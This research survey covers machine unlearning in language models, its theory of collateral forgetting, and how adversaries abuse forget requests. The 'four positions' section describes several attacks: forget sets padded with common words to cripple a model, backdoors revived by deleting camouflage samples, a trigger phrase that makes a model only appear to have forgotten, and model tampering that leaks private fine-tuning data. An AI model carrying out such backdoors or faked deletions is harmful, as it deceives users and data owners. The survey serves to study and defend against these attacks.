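# Adversarial forget requests against language model unlearning

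## What a forget request is and who could abuse one

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, without retraining it from scratch. For a large language model, the data might be a newspaper's archive, a private person's medical history or instructions for making a weapon. A forget request is a demand from a user or other outside party that the model's provider remove such data. The provider collects texts containing the unwanted knowledge (the forget set), trains the model to forget them, and deploys the altered model. Because everyone then uses the altered model, a request that damages it affects other users too. This gives a malicious requester some influence over a system that outsiders normally cannot change.

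Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, gave five reasons to unlearn: harmful replies, copyrighted text, wrong facts, users who withdraw consent to the use of their data, and content rules that change after training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, give a similar list: privacy, copyright, factual correction and safety. They say the typical request concerns a single entity, such as a person, a commercial brand or a demographic group. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, point to legal pressure from the right to erasure in European data-protection law and from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles.

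The obvious remedy is to delete the offending texts and retrain the model, but Yao and colleagues call the cost prohibitive, and *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the same reason for seeking alternatives. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) also points out that a model may have learned one fact from many texts, and someone would have to find them all. For most open-source models, outsiders cannot access the training texts.

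### The objective and the main methods

The most common alternative is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training briefly on a small, chosen set of texts. Most fine-tuning methods for unlearning fit one formula:

minimize over θ:  L_f(θ; D_f) + λ · L_r(θ; D_r)

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. D_f is the forget set, and the forget loss L_f falls as the model becomes less likely to reproduce it. D_r is the retain set, the texts the provider uses to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge, and the retain loss L_r falls as the model does better on them. The number λ sets how much L_r counts relative to L_f.

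An outsider can also influence the formula through D_f. If users supply the texts they want forgotten, they choose D_f, and the provider chooses only D_r and λ. The provider seldom knows beforehand what people will want removed, so it cannot keep a well-matched retain set ready for every request. In their survey, Ren and colleagues criticize benchmarks on this point, because some include a retain set far closer to the forget set than a real provider could expect to have.

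Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest method. Ordinary training makes each next word of a text more probable, which lowers the loss, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. GA reverses this procedure on the forget set, raising the loss. On its own, it has no retain term, no preferred replacement answer and no natural stopping point. When Yao and colleagues used it to unlearn harmful replies in OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the loss on those replies passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it answered the same prompts with blank space.

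Gradient difference (GD) combines gradient ascent (GA) on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In their experiments, Maini and colleagues paired each forget example with one randomly drawn retain example, so the amount of computation grew only with the size of the forget set. A similar method penalizes the model for drifting from its original predictions on the retain texts.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget text as a rejected answer. Its updates shrink as the text's likelihood falls relative to its likelihood under the original model. Once the model has mostly lost a text, NPO therefore barely changes the weights, whereas gradient ascent (GA) keeps pushing the text's likelihood down.

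"I don't know" training teaches the model a new answer instead of only making the old one less likely. Maini and colleagues paired each forget question with one of a hundred phrasings of "I do not know the answer" and trained the model on those pairs together with the retain set.

In task-vector subtraction, the provider first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, so that the copy learns it more thoroughly. The provider then subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference, called the task vector, is the direction in which the weights moved during fine-tuning. Finally, the provider shifts the original weights some distance in the opposite direction.

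Representation-based methods change a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. The best-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to produce a hidden state close to a fixed random vector on forget texts, and nearly the same hidden states as before on retain texts. On forget texts, the later layers then receive noise instead of the original signal.

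A provider can also leave the weights unchanged and hide the knowledge they contain by filtering prompts or answers, or by adding instructions to the prompt.

### Losing knowledge and not showing it

A model that stops answering a question may have lost the knowledge or may only be suppressing it. The survey by Ren and colleagues classifies GA, GD, NPO and task-vector subtraction as methods that aim to remove the influence of the data, and "I don't know" training and RMU as methods that aim to suppress the answer. The results do not seem to differ much between the two groups. In experiments the survey describes, a GA-trained model failed on a full question from the forget set but answered correctly when given only part of it. In another experiment, prompts with optimized endings recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Further fine-tuning, even on unrelated facts, can also bring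 forgotten material back.

Later work agrees. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing methods suppress sensitive outputs but leave the underlying knowledge in the hidden states. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three depths of unlearning: suppressed behavior, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting, meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. None of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting. When a study reports that a model forgot something, it is safest to conclude only that the model stopped producing it in that study's tests.

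According to the survey, gradient ascent (GA) turns the forget text into a cue, and the model gives ignorant or wrong answers whenever that cue appears. The original training is not undone. If that is right, an adversary who writes the forget text can influence what the cue will be.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers now use the word "unlearning" too loosely. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for a single task. Given a training set D and a precisely specified subset F, the task is to produce a model that is approximately indistinguishable from one trained on D without F. In their view, much of what is called unlearning is instead suppression, editing, or training a model to refuse. The request "forget Stephen King", for example, could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or talk about the adaptations. No subset of the training data determines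 which of these is meant, so somebody has to choose a policy.

In their more telling example, a company trains a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems and later has to make it unlearn them. If the model simply refused those problems, it would pass many current tests while keeping the mathematical skill it gained from the solutions. A model retrained without the solutions would lack whatever skill came from them.

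Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to afford retraining a frontier model just for comparison. They argue that a researcher who can't do so should name the best available substitute or describe the goal as something other than unlearning. They would also accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided each came with an explicit guarantee. Researchers are unlikely to start using "unlearning" more strictly soon, because the loose sense is as old as the field. Yao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their goal differed from matching a retrained model.

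The right baseline for measuring harm is a model retrained without the deleted data, even when nobody can build one. Retraining without a novelist's books might leave a model a little worse at imitating her genre, and that loss is part of the deletion. If the unlearned model also loses knowledge of other authors from the same publishing house, whom the remaining texts still describe, that further loss is collateral forgetting, because the request did not cover it and retraining would have avoided it.

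### Two test beds

Maini and colleagues built TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, from 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 200, make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on those authors. They also measure utility, which is how well the model still performs on everything outside the request, by asking about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto test bed for the field. Teaching the model invented facts gives experimenters close control over what it knows, but Ren and colleagues point out two drawbacks in their survey. Further training of any kind can make a model lose what it learned earlier, so a lower score on the authors it was told to forget may not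 be due to the unlearning method. Fine-tuning on such a small dataset can also lower the model's scores on real authors and the world, which makes it hard to tell how much the unlearning itself reduced utility.

RWKU, the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, uses 200 famous people whom models already know as its unlearning targets. Jin and colleagues supply only each target's name, with no forget or retain texts, so the experimenter usually has the model itself write passages about the person to serve as the forget set. The benchmark has 13,131 test items on what the model should have forgotten and 11,379 on the target's neighbors, mostly people and things linked from the target's Wikipedia page. RWKU has no retrained model for comparison, so Yoon and colleagues class it as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge. A drop on the neighbor questions is only indirect evidence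 of collateral forgetting, because nobody knows how a retrained model would have scored on them.

### Four positions for an adversary

An attacker's options depend on what they control and what they can see. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and internal states, while one with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. Shankar and colleagues add a gray-box attacker, who can't read the weights or internal states but knows something about the model, such as which family it belongs to.

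The weakest adversary, the requester, can only submit forget requests. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes this position most clearly. The user supplies the texts to forget but has no say in the algorithm, and the provider may filter those texts beforehand or fine-tune the model on clean data afterwards. In the paper's attack, the requester submits a plausible forget set in which everyday words such as "please" and "then" occur more often than they should. The aim is to make the model act ignorant whenever an ordinary user writes one of those words. Outside language models, *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) had already considered a malicious user of a machine-learning service who has black-box access and knows about as much as any normal user.

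A provider could limit abuse by accepting only a name and finding the texts itself. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) recommends this, partly because forget texts from outsiders are hard to vet. Requesters could then no longer pad forget sets with common words, because they wouldn't write the texts. This would not stop the attack that Li and colleagues study, which works through names alone. To damage a subject without mentioning it, the requester asks the provider to remove proxy entities, which are permitted entities whose internal representations overlap with the target's. The requester can measure this overlap directly if the model's weights are open, and otherwise measures it on another model of the same family. Li and colleagues call the second setting black-box, though it is gray-box by Shankar and colleagues' definitions. The requester can't measure the damage in either setting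 before sending the request.

All of this depends on a provider taking requests from the public and changing the model in response. In their survey, Ren and colleagues looked for a commercial product that openly offered unlearning and found none.

A contributor is an adversary who also placed data in the training set, and so can set up an attack before the model is trained. *ReVeil* (2025) gives an example. The attacker contributes poison samples, which teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. The attacker also contributes camouflage samples, which cancel that lesson so that the finished model looks normal. Once the model is in service, the attacker asks the provider to forget the camouflage samples, and the misbehavior returns. The contributor sees only their own data and can prepare all of it without access to the provider's model.

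The contributor is hard to deal with because the request can be genuine, since people are entitled to ask for their own data to be deleted. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the attacker requests the deletion of only unaltered samples, so a filter on forget sets has very little to catch. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) goes further on the training side by keeping the correct label on every crafted sample. However, this evidence comes from outside text generation. Shang, Chen and colleagues observed in *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) that earlier attacks that planted triggers through requests or poisoned forget data had been limited to non-generative models, such as classifiers.

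The provider has been honest so far, but Shang and colleagues' attacker is the unlearner, the party that carries out the forgetting and releases the result. In their scenario, the attacker takes an open-weight model, unlearns the required material, and publishes the new version with a claim that it complies with deletion demands. The attacker has white-box access to the data, the model and the objective. They copy a fraction of the forget set, add a trigger such as "current year: 2025" to each copied question, and train the model to keep answering those copies correctly. In the formula, the copies go into the retain term while the originals stay in the forget term. The model then appears to have forgotten a Harry Potter book when asked about it plainly, but answers correctly when the prompt begins with the trigger. This deceives people who download the model and people who believe that their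 material is gone.

The last adversary, the publisher, needs no forget request. *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who uses unlearning to tamper with a pretrained model that others will download and adapt. Any registered user can upload such a model to sites like Hugging Face. The attacker makes noisy copies of texts that a victim may hold and applies gradient ascent to the copies, while limiting how far the model's general performance falls. The attacker then publishes the model, and a victim downloads it, fine-tunes it on private data and opens the result to queries. The tampering makes the model overfit the private data, so it memorizes individual texts more closely than it otherwise would.

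From then on the publisher has only black-box access to the model, though queries return its loss as well as its text. They never see the private data or the fine-tuned weights. They use the queries to work out whether a particular text was in the victim's data, or to complete a text whose opening words they already know.

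## Theory: why gradient ascent forgets more than it is asked to

A requester can damage a model only if unlearning changes its behavior outside the forget set. Researchers have proposed two explanations for why it does. According to the overlap explanation, the weights that produce the forgotten answer also help produce other answers, so changing them affects similar prompts. According to the cue explanation, unlearning trains the model to give uninformed answers whenever words from the forget set appear. This section starts with the arithmetic of a single gradient ascent (GA) step, which also shows why the method never stops by itself.

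### One step of gradient ascent

A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score as the possible next token of a text. These scores are the logits. The model turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so a token y with logit z_y has probability

p = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The training loss on y is −log p. GA raises this loss, which means it lowers log p. The derivative of log p is 1 − p with respect to z_y, and −p_k with respect to the logit of any other token k. Suppose for now that training could adjust the logits directly. A step of size η would then make these changes:

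z_y → z_y − η(1 − p)

z_k → z_k + η·p_k, for every other token k

When p is 0.9, the logit of y falls by 0.1η. When p is 0.01, it falls by 0.99η, so the push is about ten times stronger once the model has almost lost the answer. Ordinary training uses the same expression with the opposite sign, which is harmless because 1 − p shrinks as the model learns. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) also notes that the gradient at the logits approaches zero in ordinary training but not in GA. GA also has no minimum to reach, since log p falls without limit as p approaches zero.

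GA should stop at the probability that a retrained model would give. A model retrained without a novelist's biography might still give her true year of birth a probability of 2%, because it is a plausible year. At 2%, GA still applies a push of 0.98η, so it continues to lower the probability.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran GA on the TOFU benchmark's fictitious authors, the model's utility soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. In the test that involved forgetting 1% of the authors, the model was closest at the sixth update to a model retrained without them, and then got much worse, with or without a retain loss. A provider could stop early, but the best stopping point varied from case to case, and the researchers found no pattern.

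*Stable Forgetting* proves that, under gradient ascent (GA) alone, the final-layer weights and gradients of a simple feedforward network can grow without bound. In experiments, the weights also grew excessively under gradient difference (GD), even though GD includes a retain loss. The paper attributes this growth mainly to the ascent term.

### What NPO changes

Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces GA's loss with one that has a lower bound. Let r be the probability of the forget answer under the new model divided by its probability under the original. For one answer, the NPO loss is

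(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the provider chooses. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by the weight

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 0.1, this weight is 1.00 at r = 1, 0.67 at r = 0.001 and 0.18 at r = 10^-10. Because r refers to the whole answer, an answer of 20 tokens reaches 10^-10 when the average token has fallen to about a third of its original probability. A larger β makes the weight fall sooner, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes GA.

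Zhang and colleagues proved how much this matters in logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no questions. The model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. When they tested methods for forgetting 10% of the authors in TOFU, only NPO with a retain loss came statistically close to the retrained model while keeping most of its utility.

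NPO largely prevents the runaway, but two problems remain. First, it compares the model with the original rather than with a retrained one. Suppose the probability of the novelist's year of birth starts at 0.9 and the method ought to stop when it reaches 0.02. At that point r is about 0.022 and the weight is still 0.81, so the update is about four-fifths as strong as GA's. Second, the weight changes the size of each example's update but not its direction, so NPO limits how far the model moves but has little influence on which other prompts are affected.

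### How damage reaches other prompts

A provider can't adjust the logits of one prompt alone, because training changes weights that all prompts share. In the last layer, the logit of y is the inner product of two lists of numbers: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. One list, u_y, holds the weights for the token y. The other is the hidden state h, which the earlier layers compute from the prompt. So z_y = u_y · h, and a GA step on this prompt changes the weights as follows:

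u_y → u_y − η(1 − p)·h

Now take another prompt, with hidden state h′. Its logit for y is u_y · h′, so the same step changes it by

−η(1 − p)·(h · h′)

The more similar the two hidden states are, the more of the change carries over.

Suppose the forget prompt asks for a novelist's birthplace, which is Lisbon. A second prompt asks for her sister's birthplace, also Lisbon, and a third asks for the capital of Portugal. All three hidden states have length 1, and the model initially gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.90 on each prompt. The table shows the effect of repeated steps that lower the "Lisbon" logit on the forget prompt by 10, as GA easily might, or by 4, as a method that limits the ascent might. For simplicity, the other tokens' logits stay fixed.

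| Prompt | h · h′ | Probability after a fall of 10 | Probability after a fall of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist's birthplace (forget prompt) | 1.0 | 0.0004 | 0.14 |
| Her sister's birthplace | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Capital of Portugal | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The smaller fall spares the capital of Portugal almost completely, but the sister's birthplace still drops from 0.90 to 0.20.

This calculation covers only prompts whose answer is the same token. Prompts with other answers can suffer too, because GA raises the logits of competing tokens and changes the earlier layers. More generally, when all layers are updated, a small enough step changes the log-probability of any answer in proportion to the inner product of that answer's gradient and the forget example's gradient. An attacker who writes the forget text chooses the second gradient, and so could exploit hidden overlap between entities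 that seem unrelated.

### Localized collateral forgetting

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out the pattern exactly for some simple models, using a retrained model as the baseline. They call it localized collateral forgetting because the damage concentrates near the forget set.

Their first proposition concerns linear regression with more examples than features. The features and the noise in the answers follow normal distributions, and the noise has variance σ². The provider fits the model by least squares, then runs GA on the squared error of a single example, x_f, to forget it. For any retained example x_q, the expected squared error exceeds that of the retrained model by

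(x_q · x_f)² · c · σ²

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The factor c depends on x_f and on the number and size of the steps, but not on x_q.

In the proof, each step multiplies the error on x_f by 1 + 2η|x_f|², and part of that error carries over to x_q in proportion to its overlap with x_f. If x_f has length 1 and η is 0.05, the error grows by 10% a step, and after 20 steps c is about 33. The excess error on a retained example is proportional to the square of its overlap, so an example with an overlap of 0.9 has an excess error of about 27σ², which is 81 times the roughly 0.33σ² for an example with an overlap of 0.1.

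The other two propositions concern random labeling, which trains the model on a fresh coin flip as the label of each forget example at every step. This resembles "I don't know" training more than GA, since it puts a substitute answer in place of the true one. The model is logistic regression with at least as many features as examples. No example is a combination of the others, and both the original and the retrained model fit their target logits exactly. If the provider uses no weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights during training), the logit of a retained example x_q differs from the retrained model's by

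α_q · (z_T − z_0)

where z_0 and z_T are the logits of the forget examples before and after unlearning. The numbers in α_q describe the part of x_q that a combination of forget examples can reproduce. A retained example with no such part keeps its logit. With weight decay, there is an additional term that shrinks every logit, and a provider who runs the procedure to convergence ends up with a model that gives even odds on everything.

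In the third proposition, the provider also trains on the full retain set. As the weight decay approaches zero and training converges, the unlearned model matches the retrained one (here, the model with the smallest weights that fit the retained examples) on every retained example. It may still be wrong on new examples, and testing only on the retain set would miss those errors. A new example that is a combination of training examples has a part built from retained examples and a part built from forget examples. The unlearned model's output is correct for the retained part but zero for the forget part, where the retrained model's output would usually be nonzero.

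Dolgova and Stich tested the idea on image classifiers. They deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. After GA, accuracy was lower than a retrained model's by 2.5 percentage points on all test pictures, 18.6 points on test pictures of couches, and 33.1 points on the retained couch pictures. With random labeling, the gap on the retained couch pictures was 11.4 points. It shrank to 2.2 when they replaced the random labels with the predictions of a small model trained on similar retained pictures. This supports their view that much of the damage comes from giving the forget examples targets that a retrained model would not produce.

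Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derived the corresponding gap for GD in linear regression. With a single forget example, the unlearned model's output on an input a differs from the retrained model's by

ρ · k_af · e / (1 − ρ · k_ff)

Here ρ is the strength of the ascent term relative to the retain loss, and e is the retrained model's error on the forget example. The term k_af is an inner product between the two inputs, adjusted so that directions the retain data already constrain count for less. The term k_ff measures how distinctive the forget example is relative to the retain data.

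At ρ = 0 the gap is zero, because the provider is simply retraining. Any ascent pushes the model away from the retrained one, unless the retrained model already fits the forget example perfectly. If k_ff is 0.5, the denominator doubles the gap at ρ = 1 and multiplies it by ten at ρ = 1.8. At ρ = 2 the objective no longer has a minimum, and the runaway returns despite the retain loss. NPO's formula has the same structure with an extra weight on each forget example, but it holds only approximately. For GA alone, the plain inner product applies, without the protection of the retain data.

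*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) argues that correlation between the forget and retain sets is enough to make gradient ascent fail. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should do as well on it as on new data, so lowering performance on the forget set also lowers performance on test data. The paper shows that in logistic regression, combining ascent and descent can move the model steadily further from the retrained one. In a toy example, the model ends up in a worse solution that later fine-tuning can't escape.

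### Forget text as a cue

The overlap explanation treats collateral forgetting as spillover from an attempt to erase something. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, found signs that the model learns something new instead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on some of TOFU's fictional authors, then used GD or NPO to unlearn part of that material. If unlearning had removed that part, the models should have processed the forgotten questions like questions they had never seen. Before unlearning, the hidden states for forgotten, retained and never-seen questions were mixed together. Afterwards, those for the forgotten questions were far from the other two groups. Forgetting also seemed more complete where the separation was greater, although that comparison covers only four combinations of model and method.

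Shankar and colleagues likewise conclude that GA sends the model down a new path instead of reversing the original training.

The form of GA's loss helps explain why ordinary words might become part of the cue. In their work on malicious forget sets, Ren and colleagues point out that the loss on a text is a sum over its tokens, with the model predicting each one from those before it. Their example, about an invented book, is "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". When GA lowers the probability of "Watermelon", the only context is "The author of", which is not specific to this book. When it lowers the probability of "born", the context contains both the title and the word "author", and nothing in the loss makes the model rely on the title alone. The retain loss may not correct this, because the retain texts may not contain the same ordinary words. Their attack exploits this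 by padding a forget set with common words.

### A forgotten and an ordinary question in one prompt

If forget text works as a cue, it should worsen the answer to an unrelated question in the same prompt. In their study of hidden states, Ren, Dai and colleagues asked unlearned models ordinary questions, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, followed by a question about a forgotten book. The models did well when asked only the ordinary questions. When the question about the book was added, their hidden states moved toward the region of the forgotten material, and their answers to the ordinary questions got worse.

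Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, put a question about a forgotten TOFU author and a question about a retained one in the same prompt. A model retrained without the forgotten author made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, so the ideal behavior is at least possible. A model trained to prefer "I don't know" over the forgotten answers refused the whole prompt. The GA model scored about the same on the retained question with or without the forgotten one, but this score was lower than the other methods' scores on retained questions alone. This pattern looks more like general damage than a response to the forgotten question.

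A larger set of tests gave a less favorable result for GA. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the original model's wording survived in the unlearned model's answer to an ordinary question. For a GA model that had unlearned Harry Potter, adding a question about the series to the prompt lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.14. With questions about the famous people in the RWKU benchmark, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.09 for GA and from 0.19 to 0.05 for NPO. But the paper's main results give no score for the original model on the combined prompts. Even that model might reword or shorten its answer when asked two questions at once, so some of the drop may not come from unlearning.

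### Accidental triggers and random noise

A stricter test adds a single forgotten term to an ordinary question. Thaker and colleagues took multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects from MMLU and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget texts. The accuracy of a model that had unlearned hazardous biology through representation misdirection (RMU) fell by 28 percentage points, to near the level of guessing. The original model generally did slightly better than on the unaltered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out.

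*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes such terms as accidental backdoor triggers. In this comparison, the forget set corresponds to an attacker's poison samples, its tokens to the triggers, and the disrupted hidden state to the misbehavior. In the paper's version of the "SARS-CoV-2" test, accuracy fell relative to the original model by an average of 23.3% for three RMU-type methods and 43.3% for six preference-based methods, including versions of NPO.

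Hu and colleagues got a different result when they drew the inserted terms from a longer list. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% for RMU but changed by less than one percentage point for GA and plain NPO. They suggest that GA and NPO make the inserted terms improbable, which would help the model reject them as answers. The two results for NPO are hard to reconcile. Both groups unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, but they used different inserted terms and training settings, and neither paper isolates the cause.

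Dang and colleagues also offer a theory. They assume that a forget token in an ordinary prompt adds small, normally distributed noise, centered on zero, to the hidden state. The output then shifts randomly too, and larger noise shifts it more. They predicted that RMU models would become more fragile if the provider pushed forget texts toward a larger random vector, and their experiments showed this. But the assumption is hard to reconcile with their comparison to a trigger, because noise centered on zero has no preferred direction, while a trigger should push the hidden state in a consistent one, as Ren, Dai and colleagues observed.

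Their remedy is random noise augmentation. During unlearning, the provider runs each retain text through a frozen copy of the original model and adds a little random noise to the hidden state at one layer. The unlearned model then learns to match the noisy result. The aim is to make it less sensitive to the small disturbances that a forget token causes. Let u be the variance of the token's disturbance, v the variance of the added noise, and g the ratio of the loss gradient with the token to the gradient without it. Under their assumptions, the probability that the treated model's loss does not rise when the token appears is approximately

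1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( √(u/v) / (1 + g) )

If u and v are equal and g is 1, this comes to about 0.35. The guaranteed probability can approach 0.5 but never exceed it.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. On average, the noise recovered 66.3% of the lost accuracy for methods of the RMU type and 51.7% for the preference-based ones. Recovery ranged from 18.5% for one version of NPO to 91.4% for a method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know". Scores on unmodified tests stayed about the same. Too much noise reduced the benefit. These results concern honest users who happen to mention a forgotten term. The noise doesn't erase the forgotten knowledge, and Dang and colleagues designed it for unmanipulated forget sets.

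### Telling the explanations apart

Failures on mixed prompts don't distinguish between the two explanations. A prompt that contains forget text will often have a hidden state similar to the forget prompt's, so overlap could also explain the failure. Prompts that contain forget text but have a dissimilar hidden state, or the reverse, provide better evidence.

One such prompt asks about a close neighbor of the forgotten subject without using any distinctive words from the forget set. The model should do badly if overlap is responsible, and well if it is responding only to a cue in the wording. In image classifiers, where the test involves no words, performance on neighboring classes fell. For language models, the closest equivalent is measured losses on related facts.

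The multiple-choice test reverses this by adding only a term from the forget set to an unrelated question. RMU's large losses there support the cue explanation. So does the earlier finding that a shortened question could bring back a forgotten answer, which would be impossible if GA had destroyed the knowledge.

Overlap better explains why a long GA run ends in gibberish on all kinds of prompts, including those with no forgotten term. Both processes probably occur, in proportions that depend on the method and on how long the provider trains. A provider would want retain texts about the forgotten subject's neighbors to defend against overlap, and ordinary prompts that happen to contain words from the forget set to defend against a cue.

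### From linear models to transformers

Ren and colleagues note in their survey that no theory yet guarantees that GA-based methods remove the influence of data from a large language model. There is a similar gap in the theory of collateral damage, where nearly all exact results concern linear models.

In a transformer, the formula with h · h′ applies only to the last layer, and only while the hidden states stay fixed. Unlearning usually changes the earlier layers too, so the hidden states and their overlaps change during training. The version with gradients includes every layer, but it is accurate only for small steps.

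Some assumptions also fit real requests poorly. Zhang and colleagues' proof about the speed of GA and NPO assumes that there are at least as many features as forget examples and that the forget examples barely overlap. A request about one person would instead involve many overlapping texts on nearly the same subject. Dolgova and Stich's result for GA covers only one deleted example, and their results for several examples concern random labeling. A real provider would more likely apply GA or NPO to many texts at once.

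The derivations assume plain gradient descent, but Zhang and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer in their TOFU experiments. AdamW rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients, so if NPO's weight shrinks all the gradients together, AdamW may partly cancel that shrinking.

Zhao and colleagues extended their formulas to nonlinear models by treating the network as approximately linear near the retrained solution. They checked the formulas on image classifiers, and for language models they tested measures of overlap that a provider can compute before unlearning. It seems reasonable to expect the same general pattern in transformers, with GA doing more damage on prompts whose gradients resemble those of the forget set, and the damage growing as GA continues. The formulas are less likely to predict the exact amount of damage, because the long GA runs that do the most damage also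 take the model far from the retrained solution, where the approximation is weakest.

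## Measurements with honest requests: what else a model loses

Theory suggests that unlearning does most of its damage close to the forget set, and experiments with language models support this. The experiments also show how much damage an honest request does. This is the baseline for judging attacks, because a malicious request matters only to the extent that it does more damage than an honest one.

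### Neighboring people and facts

In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making Llama 3 8B forget famous people from RWKU. They tested each unlearned model on the person, on the person's neighbors and on MMLU. The first two scores are ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's wording that appears, in order, in the model's answer. The MMLU score is the percentage of correct answers.

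| Method | Forgotten person | Neighbors | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent (GA) | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| Gradient difference (GD) | 68.8 | 81.4 | 63.6 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| Training on refusals | 58.7 | 77.9 | 63.6 |

GA lowered the model's score on the neighbors by 7.8 points, almost as much as on the person it was meant to forget (8.5 points). NPO made the model forget far more and lowered the neighbor score by 15.5 points. The MMLU score hardly changed in either case. Across all 15 variants in the comparison, it stayed between 62.7 and 63.6, while the neighbor score ranged from 61.4 to 81.4.

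Xu and colleagues then looked at which retained answers suffered. They measured how far each retain text's hidden state h lay from the forget set, using the distance

d = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

where μ is the average hidden state of the forget texts and Σ describes how much those states vary in each direction. The closer a text was to the forget set, the more its answer deteriorated after unlearning, as one would expect if overlapping hidden states spread the damage. The ranking by distance barely changed during training (the rank correlation was 0.998), so a provider can compute it once beforehand.

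They used this ranking to decide how often to train on each retain text. The text ranked k among the K closest gets the weight

w = 1 + b · (1 − k/K)

and every text outside that group has a weight of 1. With b = 3, the closest text comes up almost four times as often as a distant one. In one version of their unlearning method, this raised the neighbor score from 65.3 to 71.1 with almost no effect on forgetting. The original model scored 87.6, so most of the loss remained.

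Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the loss on a much finer scale of distance. They started from WMDP, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge about weapons, and extracted 584 topics from its biology part. For each topic they retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles and had a language model write five questions about each article, which gave 352,961 questions after removing duplicates. The articles quickly become less related to the topic. For example, the seventh article for "2001 anthrax attacks" is about a data leak at the genetic testing company 23andMe. For their main results, they therefore measured distance by the similarity of the articles' numerical representations rather than by rank in the list.

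All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B did the most damage near the forgotten topics. For most of them accuracy recovered with distance, but GD was one of the exceptions, with steep losses at every distance. Three other base models gave nearly identical curves, which suggests that the pattern depends mainly on the unlearning method. Some of the loss closest to the target may be intended, since a provider removing knowledge of anthrax weapons might also want the model to know less about related microbes. The losses farther away are harder to justify, so *PreUnlearn* (2026), which is about predicting damage before unlearning, also measures distant subjects separately. An attacker can exploit the damage to nearby topics by asking the provider to remove a permitted topic close to the real target.

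These losses are measured against the original model, not a retrained one, so retraining might have caused some of them too, though probably only a small part. The MUSE benchmark, in which models forget news articles or the Harry Potter books, does include retrained models. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reports retained-knowledge scores of 54.6 for the original model and 55.3 for the retrained one on the news, and 69.4 and 69.0 on the books. Retraining barely changed these scores, although it could have a larger effect on answers about a forgotten person's closest associates.

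### What general benchmarks miss

MMLU averages over many subjects, most of them far from what the provider removed. If questions close to the forgotten subject make up 2% of a test, a drop of 20 points on those questions lowers the overall score by only 0.4 points. Rinberg and colleagues note that an earlier study scored the same eight methods on MMLU and found very little loss.

Utility tests sometimes reuse the training material. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) followed earlier practice and used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as the retain set for three gradient-based and preference-based methods. The usual utility score for those methods also comes from TruthfulQA, so a good score mainly shows that the model retained what it had just been trained on.

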